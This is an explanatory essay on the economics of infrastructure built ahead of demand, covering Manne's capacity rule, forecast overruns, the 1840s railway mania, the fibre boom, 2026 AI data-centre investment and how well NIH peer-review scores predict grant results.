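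The share of the benefits a country keeps also depends on which cost its purchases reduce. Nemet thinks learning by doing may matter more in installing solar panels than in making them, and that what installers learn tends to stay local because it concerns local roofs, permits and customers. As panels get cheaper, installation becomes a larger part of the total cost, so a country can keep more of the benefits of a subsidy by paying for installation skills than for panels.

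## Infrastructure built ahead of demand

Builders of railways, reservoirs and undersea cables often pay for capacity that nobody will need for years. One reason is that large structures cost less per unit of capacity. For example, a pipe twice as wide needs about twice as much steel and carries at least four times as much water. Another reason is that many users come only once the network exists, because few companies will put a factory beside a railway line that might never open.

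The case for building ahead is weaker where capacity comes in small units. Kasper and Lior write that a conventional water supply project has to be large from the start and may be under-used at first, while desalination plants can grow module by module as demand rises.

### How many years ahead to build

The economist Alan Manne worked out how much spare capacity to build into a new pipeline, steel plant or motorway. His *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth* (1961) deals with uncertain demand, but the simplest case assumes that demand grows by the same amount every year forever. *Capital Investment Planning* (Trippi, 1972) derives the rule for that case, assuming also that capacity must always cover demand and that facilities never wear out. The builder puts up a facility large enough for t years of growth, waits until demand fills it, and then builds another of the same size.

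A facility sized for t years of demand growth costs k × t^a, where k is the cost of a facility sized for one year's growth and a is the scale exponent. Cost is proportional to size when a is 1, but when a is 0.7, doubling the size raises the cost by only 62 percent.

Let C be the present value of all construction costs from now on. After t years the builder faces exactly the same problem again, so

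C = k × t^a + exp(−rt) × C

where r is the discount rate. Solving for C gives

C = k × t^a / (1 − exp(−rt))

Making t 1 percent longer raises the top of this fraction by a percent and the bottom by rt / (exp(rt) − 1) percent. The cost is lowest when the two are equal:

a = rt / (exp(rt) − 1)

When a is 0.7, the solution is rt = 0.675, so the builder should build about 13.5 years ahead at a 5 percent discount rate and under 7 years ahead at 10 percent.

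| Scale exponent a | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 years | 25 years | 18 years | 13 years |
| 0.7 | 23 years | 13.5 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 0.9 | 7 years | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years |

Moderate errors in how far ahead to build add little to the total cost. At a 5 percent discount rate, if a facility's cost rises with the 0.7 power of its capacity, the cheapest plan is to build each facility to cover 13.5 years of demand growth. Building for either 5 or 30 years of growth costs about 11 percent more, and adding a small facility every year costs 63 percent more.

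Manne also let demand vary randomly around its trend. The formula stays the same, except that a lower number replaces r. If demand grows by 1 unit a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 units, the rate in the formula falls from 5 to about 4.6 percent, and the best interval between expansions rises from 13.5 to 14.8 years. Random growth makes the date of the next expansion uncertain, which raises the expected present value of its cost, so it is worth paying slightly more now to delay that expansion.

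Even a bad forecast adds little to total cost in this model. Suppose the builder plans for 13.5 years of growth and demand then grows half as fast as expected. The facility takes 27 years to fill, but if the builder sizes later facilities correctly, the total cost is only about 6 percent higher than with perfect foresight. However, Manne's rule only finds the cheapest way to serve demand that somebody has already decided to serve, and the model leaves out revenue. The owner would sell only half the expected extra output in each of the first 13 years, and an owner who had borrowed to build could go bankrupt long before year 27.

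### How wrong the forecasts are

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, and his colleagues compared planners' forecasts for large projects with the actual results. Their cost sample covers 258 projects in 20 countries over 70 years, according to Postrel's *Too many public works built on rosy scenarios*. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) reports that their traffic sample has 183 road and 27 rail projects in 14 countries.

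| Forecast | Average outcome compared with the forecast | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail construction cost | 45% higher | 38 |
| Bridge and tunnel construction cost | 34% higher | 62 |
| Road construction cost | 20% higher | 30 |
| Rail traffic | 51% lower | 28 |
| Road traffic | 9.5% higher | 44 |

Nine in ten projects went over budget. Nine in ten rail demand forecasts were too high, and one in eight was more than 400 percent too high. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20 percent, but they were nearly right on average because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Neither rail nor road forecasts improved over the decades in the data.

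Suppose planners forecast a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 for a railway. If it has the average cost overrun and traffic shortfall for rail projects, and benefits are proportional to traffic, the actual ratio is 0.5. A road with the same forecast ratio and the average errors for road projects ends up at about 1.4.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, reject the idea that such estimates are unbiased. Their sample has 2,062 projects, including dams, power plants and buildings, according to Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects*. The size of an overrun depends on the starting estimate, and would be smaller if counted from the signing of the contract. For an appraisal, the estimate at the time of the decision is the right one to check, because the decision relied on it. The traffic figures are less conclusive for infrastructure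 built ahead of demand, because they come from the first year of operation and users may arrive later.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) offers two explanations for overly favorable forecasts. Planners may honestly be too optimistic, or they may distort the numbers to win approval. Choosing projects by their forecasts makes both problems worse. If ten cities propose equally good lines and their estimates differ only by chance, a government that picks the highest estimates will be disappointed even though nobody lied.

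### Whether ignorance can help

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulty could be useful. In the 1960s he studied eleven development projects and described a "Hiding Hand" that conceals a project's problems from its planners. People take on a task they would never have started if they had known how hard it was, and then have to be inventive because they are stuck with it. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) notes that Hirschman accepted limits to this, since a project can also lose money.

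Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested Hirschman's idea on a much larger sample and rejected it. If Hirschman were right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. This was rare, and more often planners had underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. Flyvbjerg also accused Hirschman of misrepresenting his own cases. Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, replied in 2018 that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man.

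Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose a project is forecast to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120, but actually costs 150 and brings 130. If the builder discovers the overrun after spending 60, finishing costs another 90 and brings 130, so it is right to finish. People may later admire the ingenuity that got it done, but the project still lost 20 overall, and an honest forecast would have stopped it. Hirschman's argument works only where the struggle produces something valuable that the planners had not counted. His eleven cases can show that this happens, but not how often.

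Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which corrects a new project's estimates by how far similar finished projects missed theirs. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI applied the method for the British Department for Transport in 2004. They found that a rail budget had to be raised by 40 percent to have a 50 percent chance of being enough, and by 57 percent to have an 80 percent chance.

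Errors in past forecasts are a better guide than the promoter's optimism, but only if the new project resembles the old ones. A larger budget may also encourage managers to spend it. A promoter who skews the numbers can skew the choice of comparison projects too, so someone with no stake in approval should choose them.

### What American railways were worth

Some infrastructure has been worth far more than its builders earned from it, but economists disagree about how much more. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to carry the farm goods of 1890 by canal, river and wagon than by rail. The difference, which he called the social saving, was about 2.7 percent of national income. He thought his method gave an upper bound, because without railways people would have shipped less or farmed elsewhere. The economist Paul David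 disagreed, partly because cheap transport may help other industries grow and become more efficient.

Comparing counties that had railways with counties that did not would not settle the question. A new line helps a county's farmers reach buyers, but it also brings them new competitors and affects counties far from the track. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck therefore calculated each county's "market access", which is higher when more people live within cheap reach:

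Market access = sum over all other counties of (population × transport cost^(−θ))

The exponent θ measures how strongly transport costs discourage trade. One new link changes the cheapest route between many pairs of counties, so this sum captures effects far from the line.

In their working paper *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) found that a 1 percent rise in a county's market access was associated with a 1.1 percent rise in the value of its farmland. Removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of farmland by 64 percent. More canals would have offset only 13 percent of the loss, and better country roads 20 percent. The published version, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), lowers the 64 percent to 60, a loss of roughly 4.9 billion dollars. At the interest rates farmers paid, that was equivalent to about 390 million dollars a year, or about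 3.2 percent of national income. This is similar to Fogel's total for agriculture, which he reached by a quite different method.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* extends the market access approach to factories. ITIF (2020) gives its main result as a national income 25 percent lower in 1890 without railways. Most of the gap between 3 and 25 percent comes from Fogel's assumption that an extra dollar of materials or labour produces a dollar's worth of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that it produced more, because many manufacturers were using too little of both. When better market access led factories to expand, output rose by more than costs.

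Whichever figure is right, it measures the loss from removing the entire network, so it cannot be used to judge whether the last thousand miles were worth laying.

### The British railway mania of the 1840s

Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845, almost all of it privately financed. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a smaller railway mania in the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Investors expected new lines to pay well too, and Parliament, which had to approve each one, authorised them rapidly.

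| Year | Miles authorised |
|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 |
| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1848 | 371 |
| 1850 | 8 |

British railway spending peaked in 1847 at about 44 million pounds, when the whole national budget was about 50 million. An index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849, a loss of 64 percent. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) explains that companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. By 1852 they had built about 60 percent of the authorised miles.

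Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue came in 30 to 40 percent below forecast, and running the trains took half of revenue instead of the expected 40 percent. Official projections had put profits at about 7 percent of capital, or 7 pounds a year on an investment of 100 pounds, from revenue of 11.67 pounds. With revenue 35 percent lower, running costs at half of revenue, and capital of 150 pounds, the profit is 3.79 pounds, or 2.5 percent. Projections for the lines of the 1830s were 10 to 15 percent, so the same overruns and shortfalls would have left them with 3.6 to 5.4 percent.

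Specialists known as traffic takers predicted a railway's revenue by counting the passengers and goods on existing roads and canals. Their method worked very well in the 1830s but failed in the 1840s, partly because it did not allow for competition between railways. The lines finished in the 1830s were therefore a poor reference class for the new ones.

Investors also failed to consider how much revenue all the projects would need in total. Odlyzko calculates that their hopes implied railway revenue of about 60 million pounds by the early 1850s, ten times the 1845 figure and more than a tenth of national income. Actual revenue in 1852 was 15 million. Investors were right that railways would grow, but the growth took much longer than they expected. Revenue reached 109 million in 1905, and the network peaked in the early 1920s at about 24,000 miles, roughly the size enthusiasts had expected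 by 1851. Such delays greatly reduce the value of an investment, since at a 5 percent discount rate a pound that arrives 50 years late is worth less than 9 pence.

Ordinary shareholders lost the most. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway started at 50 pounds, once reached 120, and stood at 20 in 1849. Holders of bonds and preference shares, whom the companies paid first, almost always did well, and so did owners of smaller lines that bigger companies had bought at high prices. Passengers and shippers gained too. Before the railways, coal could double in price within a dozen miles of the mine, even on good roads.

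The new lines were soon in use, but they may still have been built too early. Postponing a line by a year saves a year's interest on its cost but loses the first year's benefits, so waiting is better as long as the interest is larger. At 5 percent interest, waiting a year would have saved 7.50 pounds on the line in the example, which cost 150 pounds, and lost its owners 3.79 pounds of profit. If profit grew by 4 percent a year, they should have waited about 17 years. Building at once was worthwhile for society only if passengers and shippers gained at least another 3.71 pounds a year beyond the fares they paid. That is plausible for a line that brought cheap coal to a town, but much less so for the second line between the same two places.

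Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, quotes the financial historian William Quinn as saying that the railway bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes trouble, while much of Europe planned its railways centrally. Building a line in the wrong place can waste almost its whole cost, far more than the interest wasted by building a useful line too early.

### The fibre boom around 2000

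Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the total length of long-distance optical fibre strands in the United States fivefold. Better lasers and receivers let each strand carry about 100 times as much data. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman had published figures in 1998 that were enough to predict the fourfold rise:

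| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Companies believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling every year. They also mistakenly applied that growth rate to the whole network, which mostly carried other traffic. If Internet traffic had doubled every four months, by the end of 2001 it alone would have been about 410 times the total network traffic of 1997, not far from the capacity the companies created.

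Gerena reports in *Beyond the Turmoil* that the price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from 1.8 million dollars a year in 2000 to 590,000 in 2001 and 194,000 in 2002. The excess capacity was in lines between cities. Many small towns and rural areas still had slow or expensive connections because builders had crowded onto the same busy routes.

Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, argues that the overbuilding was smaller than it looked. By 2001 there were 19 national networks, but most of the new route miles were swaps or leases of space in another company's conduit. Only three entrants, Qwest, Level 3 and Williams, built large new routes. Odlyzko's figures do not contradict this, because Hogendorn counts the length of routes, while Odlyzko counts strands and what each could carry. Much of the idle capacity was extra strands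 in trenches that companies had to dig anyway, or channels that would cost nothing until a company bought the equipment to use them.

Laying spare fibre can be sensible even when nobody knows whether it will be needed. Suppose a trench costs 100 dollars and extra fibre in it costs 10. Digging again to add the fibre in ten years would cost 110 dollars, which has a present value of about 68 dollars at 5 percent. The extra fibre is therefore worth laying now if the chance of needing it by then is at least about 15 percent. This reasoning doesn't extend to lasers and receivers, which owners can add in stages as demand grows and which get cheaper every year.

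Much of the fibre went unused for years. A 2001 study of 13 large carriers found they were using only 7 to 8 percent of their fibre, according to VoIP and ENUM's *No Information Super Traffic Jam?* (2007). eWeek's *Study* (2001) describes a forecast, made with help from the carriers, that traffic would use up most of the spare capacity on major routes within three years. That forecast was wrong, and in 2007 Odlyzko still estimated that one or two strands could carry all the Internet traffic in the United States, and most routes had hundreds.

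Companies laid ten cables worth 10 billion dollars across the North Atlantic between 1998 and 2003 (International Business Times, *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*). The next one, Hibernia Express, was announced as ready for service in September 2015, over 12 years later (Marine Technology News, *Hibernia Express Ready for Service*, 2015). Delaying half of that spending by 12 years would have cut the present value of the companies' costs by about 2.8 billion dollars at a 7 percent discount rate, even if cables had not improved in the meantime. But no company could count on its rivals to wait, and each hoped to sign up customers before the others did.

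The owners and their lenders bore the losses from building too fast. Global Crossing, which built many of the undersea cables, had once been worth more than 50 billion dollars. It owed creditors 12.4 billion when it agreed to sell a majority stake for 250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. Users and universities gained from the low prices. Corbato and Cotter (2005) describe American research networks using the slump to acquire their own dark fibre.

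### Lifetime, other uses and ownership

Idle capacity does less harm if the asset lasts a long time. Suppose an asset ages whether or not anyone uses it, and its yearly benefit is constant once demand arrives. At a 5 percent discount rate, an asset with a 60-year life loses 47 percent of the present value of its benefits if it sits idle for its first 12 years. An asset with a 15-year life loses 85 percent, and one with a 10-year life loses everything. Railway embankments can last for more than a century and buried fibre for decades, but the electronics at the ends of a cable and the chips in AI data centres go out of date within years.

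An asset that has other possible uses is also a less risky investment. Railway companies' strips of land later proved valuable to the telecoms industry, since new rights of way are very expensive to acquire. Qwest began as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad, and Williams was a gas pipeline company. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have forecast that benefit, but an appraiser can ask whether a route, building or power connection would be useful to a different industry. Hogendorn distinguishes the route, which nobody can move, from locomotives and telephone switches, which an owner can sell or send elsewhere. A wrong guess about the route is therefore more expensive.

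A railway usually survives bankruptcy. Hogendorn cites Arthur Hadley, who explained in 1885 that an insolvent American line came back with less debt and the same track, so the number of competitors did not fall and prices stayed low. Low prices helped shippers but could ruin solvent competitors. Fibre companies that only leased their routes, however, could withdraw permanently. EPIK, for example, shrank from a national network to its home state of Florida.

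Global Crossing's network kept running under a new owner. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5 percent of the company for $250 million in December 2003, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003), which values the whole company at about $407 million. An owner who paid so little can charge low prices and still make money. Customers benefit only while rival networks exist, because a buyer who acquired them all could raise prices or close some routes. A government that helps pay for such a network can protect its users by requiring any later owner to keep the capacity open to all customers on the same terms.

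## AI data centres as a current case

An AI data centre combines a building that can last for decades with chips that may be out of date within a few years. Its owner therefore has much less time to wait for demand than the owner of a railway. Companies are building these centres now, and nobody yet knows how the investment will turn out.

### The spending and the borrowing

Four American companies do much of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital budgets that they announce for 2026, in billions of dollars:

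| Company | Budget in January | Budget in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

They spent over 210 billion dollars in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of that went to things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, reported on 17 November 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to 115.8 billion dollars, according to Xinhua.

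The cloud companies have paid for most of this from their operating cash flow, but that cash is running short. In June, *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, showed capital spending by these four companies and Oracle on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It estimates their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

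The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that trouble at one company will spread to its lenders, suppliers and customers. It also thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital.

### What the AI companies earn

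Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the main companies that train and sell AI models, are also among the largest buyers of computing. Anthropic's figures come from documents it filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's come from what it told investors.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
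| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Operating result in the previous quarter | +$1.0 billion | −$10.1 billion |

Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on 5.0 billion dollars of computing rented at short notice and 2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, it made a profit of 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's losses grew even though its revenue rose by about half (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

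Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its current annualized revenue.

### How long each part lasts

| Asset | How long it can keep earning | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Decades | Ordinary cloud computing |
| Power supply and grid connection | Decades | Any large user of electricity |
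| Chips and servers | About three to six years, with much dispute | Less demanding AI work |
| Trained models | Months to a year or two | Helping to train later models |

Trained models lose their lead fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in October 2026 the best model that anyone could download scored as well on hacking tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A company that stops training new models can therefore expect free or cheap competitors to catch up within a year or so.

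Companies choose how many years to spread the cost of a chip over, and the choice changes their reported profit. In their accounts for 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet used six years for servers and Meta used five and a half. Amazon had cut the assumed life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. If $100 of chips earn $30 a year after running costs, spreading their cost over six years means a yearly charge of $16.67 and a reported profit of $13.33. Spreading it over three years means a charge of $33.33 and a reported loss of $3.33, although the chips earn the same cash.

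In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued that Nvidia's chips last only two to three years. He estimated that, by assuming longer lives, the big companies would understate their costs by 176 billion dollars between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they stay in use that long.

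The evidence so far supports Nvidia's view of how long its chips stay in use. Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in late 2025 that its chips from the 2020 generation were fully booked and that a batch from the 2022 generation had found a new customer at 95 percent of its original price. He has an interest in saying so, but five-year-old chips with paying customers are hard to reconcile with a three-year life. Evidence on prices is more mixed. Amazon cut the rental price of some older Nvidia chips by up to 45 percent in June 2025. By the following spring computing was scarce, and rents for Blackwell, a newer Nvidia generation, had nearly doubled, according to the newsletter FutureParty. Old chips are easier to rent out when computing is scarce, so these cases are weak evidence of what the same chips would earn in a glut.

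### What 100 dollars of chips has to earn

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. If it is 10 percent and the chips earn the same amount at the end of every year, the income needed to break even is

100 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^(−N))

where N is the number of years the chips last. That comes to 40 dollars a year over three years, 26 over five and 23 over six.

Rents usually fall as better chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Next year, then, 67 dollars should buy what 100 dollars buys today. If chips were plentiful, nobody would pay more for an old chip than for equal performance from a new one, so rents would fall by about 33 percent a year. When income falls by a fraction f each year, the income needed in year one is

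100 × (0.10 + f) / (1 − ((1 − f) / 1.10)^N)

| Yearly fall in income | Three years | Five years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $26 | $23 |
| 20% | $49 | $38 | $35 |
| 33% | $56 | $47 | $45 |
| 50% | $66 | $61 | $61 |

At steady rents, extending the chips' life from three years to six cuts the required income by 43 percent. When income falls by a third each year, the same extension cuts it by only 18 percent, because the extra years bring in little. The argument over accounting lives therefore matters less than how fast rents fall, but accounts can still mislead. If income falls by 33 percent a year and chips that cost 100 dollars just break even over six years, their remaining income after year three is worth about 25 dollars. An owner who writes them off evenly over six years still lists them at 50 dollars.

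These figures are income after electricity and other running costs, which don't fall along with rents. Suppose running costs are 10 dollars a year and rents fall by 33 percent a year. The chips then have to bring in about 65 dollars in rent in year one, or 55 after running costs, compared with 47 in the table. By year six the rent would be under 9 dollars, less than the running costs, and the owner would switch the chips off.

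The cost of capital matters less than either of these factors. Raising it from 10 to 12 percent adds only 5 percent to the yearly income required from a five-year chip, compared with 14 percent for a building that lasts 20 years.

The same method gives a rough test of the cloud companies' budgets. Suppose 60 percent of the 730 billion dollars goes on chips that last five years and the rest on buildings and power that last twenty. If rents stay steady, the investment has to earn about 150 billion dollars a year. If chip income falls by a third each year, it has to earn about 240 billion in the first year. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in 108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, out of which they must also pay staff and other costs.

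The investment could still make money despite that gap. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI labs use only part of the world's AI computing, and the cloud companies also rent it to other customers and run their own products on it. The two labs' combined revenue also grew by almost half in one quarter, and two more quarters of such growth would take it to nearly 240 billion a year. But the cloud companies must also earn a return on their 2027 spending, and Anthropic's quarterly growth has already slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent.

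### The investors' case

Investors mainly argue that demand for computing exceeds supply. In spring 2026, Anthropic tightened its subscribers' usage limits at busy times and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the supply of and demand for AI computing in tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could run a large open model at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, with long requests at the low end. It put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so there may have been plenty of spare capacity for short requests. But it estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At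 those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models behind today's demand are.

Investors also expect better models to create new customers. On Epoch AI's combined index of test results, the best models have gained 14 points a year since companies introduced models that reason step by step, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't. Better models can also run on old chips, so progress in software may increase the revenue from those chips.

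The most ambitious argument for building AI data centres is that AI will speed up research, starting with research on AI itself. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently" reach the threshold it set for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents has recently doubled about every month. But this measures the computing the researchers consume, and the benefit could be growing more slowly.

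On this view, today's losses are investments in the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that each model can be profitable while the company as a whole is not. Suppose each model earns twice its training cost the following year. The first costs 100 dollars, and each year's model costs 3.5 times as much as the last, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training costs are growing. The company loses 100 dollars in the first year, 150 in the second and 525 in the third, although every model is profitable. But if the third model is the last and earns back only half of its 1,225-dollar cost, its loss of about 610 dollars exceeds the 450 that the first two made.

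### The sceptics' case

Sceptics worry first about circular financing, in which a chip maker or cloud company invests in an AI lab and the lab spends the money on the investor's chips or computing. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, which has committed about 121 billion dollars to Google's cloud. If a supplier invests 10 billion dollars in a lab that spends all of it with the supplier, the supplier reports 10 billion dollars of sales before any outside customer has paid for anything. Such a deal can make sense for both companies, but the sales are poor evidence of demand. If the lab fails, the supplier loses both its stake and a customer.

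Sceptics also doubt that AI companies can keep prices up. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, thinks model makers are heading towards being "low-margin commodity infrastructure providers". He also attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development. Anthropic's accounts give some support to his view of pricing. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about 600 million dollars between the second and third quarters, offsetting about a tenth of the growth from other sources. OpenAI has had difficulty predicting its own revenue. In October it reported a yearly rate of about 50 billion dollars, 20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

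Falling prices can ruin investors and still benefit everyone else, as they did in the fibre and railway booms. Data centres could therefore lose money for their owners and still bring a high social return.

Sceptics and investors forecast different growth in both the supply of AI computing capacity and the demand for it. *Exponential Growth Squared*, from the investor newsletter Asymmetric Investing, considers supply growing as much as eightfold, and calculates that there will be too much capacity by 2027 if demand grows five- to sevenfold a year. If supply instead grows 3.4-fold, which is Epoch AI's figure, the same growth in demand would outrun it. Whether a forecast shows a glut or a shortage therefore depends on how quickly chips and models become more efficient, which sceptics and investors both tend to treat as settled.

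### What waiting a year saves and costs

A company that spends 100 dollars on chips today gives up the 10 dollars that money could have earned over the year. If it waited a year, it could buy the same performance for 67 dollars, saving 33. The first year's use of the chips therefore costs about 43 dollars, and waiting is better if the chips would earn less than that in their first year, after running costs.

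Performance per dollar has improved in bursts, which the average hides. It barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Waiting through 2023 therefore saved a company almost nothing on chips, but holding out for Blackwell got it about twice as much performance for its money. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power overall.

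Waiting can also be expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 5.0 billion dollars on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company that stops buying also falls behind quickly. If it owned 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and bought nothing for a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, its share would fall below 4 percent.

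The best compromise is to commit early to the parts of a data centre that take longest to build and last longest, and to order most of the chips much later. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that waits until demand is certain to secure the land, building and grid connection will open about two years late. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt site at New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, at about 35 billion dollars. If 21 billion of that is chips, a one-year wait for electricity after the site is finished would cost the owner about 3.5 billion in lost returns and 7 billion in chip depreciation. If the owner had not yet bought the chips, the same delay would cost 1.4 billion.

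### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

| Observation | Would favour investors | Would favour sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for chips bought in 2024 and 2025 | Fall by less than 20% a year | Fall by 33% a year or more |
| Accounting lives | Companies keep five to six years without large write-offs | Companies shorten them or write off chips early |
| Anthropic's adjusted profit margin as long-term computing replaces short-term | Rises above 19% | Stays below 15% |
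| Source of revenue growth | Many industries | Still mostly software development |
| Who pays for computing | Customers' payments cover a growing share | Labs rely on new money from their suppliers |
| Large sites that open in 2028 | Fill within months | Stand partly empty, or owners resell capacity at a loss |

The rents are the most useful of these because they enter the break-even calculation directly and don't depend on accounting choices. But a chip shortage would keep rents up even for badly outdated chips, so a year of steady rents in 2027 would be weak evidence about rents in year five.

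The most direct test of the 2026 budgets will come in 2028, when sites that companies began in 2026 should open. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have computing power equivalent to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest site it now knows of. Growth in AI revenue would not by itself show that the investment had paid off, since British railway revenue also grew for decades after most shareholders had lost their money.

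## Choosing and continuing projects whose payoff cannot be foreseen

The owner of a data centre will know within a few years whether customers came, but a funder of research may wait decades to find out what a project was worth. Until then, the funder has to choose among proposals and keep paying for some of them with very little evidence.

### How well reviewers predict results

Most public funders ask experts to score proposals, then fund those with the best scores. In a 2015 *Science* paper, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether those scores predict results at the NIH. For each of 137,215 project grants funded between 1980 and 2008, they counted the resulting papers, the citations to those papers and the patents that built on them. An application's score is its percentile rank within its review panel, so lower is better.

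Because good scores could simply reflect the applicants' fame, Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, degrees and university. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. It was also associated with 22 percent fewer papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations, which is some evidence against the complaint that panels can't recognise exceptional ideas.

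Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and found the scores much less predictive. They kept the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half is paired at random with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out, and even among those with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent earned no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels pick the best fifth of applications and then choose which of those to fund by lottery.

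Both analyses can be right, because citations vary so much from grant to grant. The median grant in Li and Agha's data earned 116 citations, and the mean was 291. An average difference of 15 percent is useful to an agency with thousands of grants, but it hardly helps anyone guess which of two good proposals will do better. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust citations for the year of the grant, which adds variation that no reviewer could have predicted, so the 1 percent figure may slightly understate how well reviewers predict citations.

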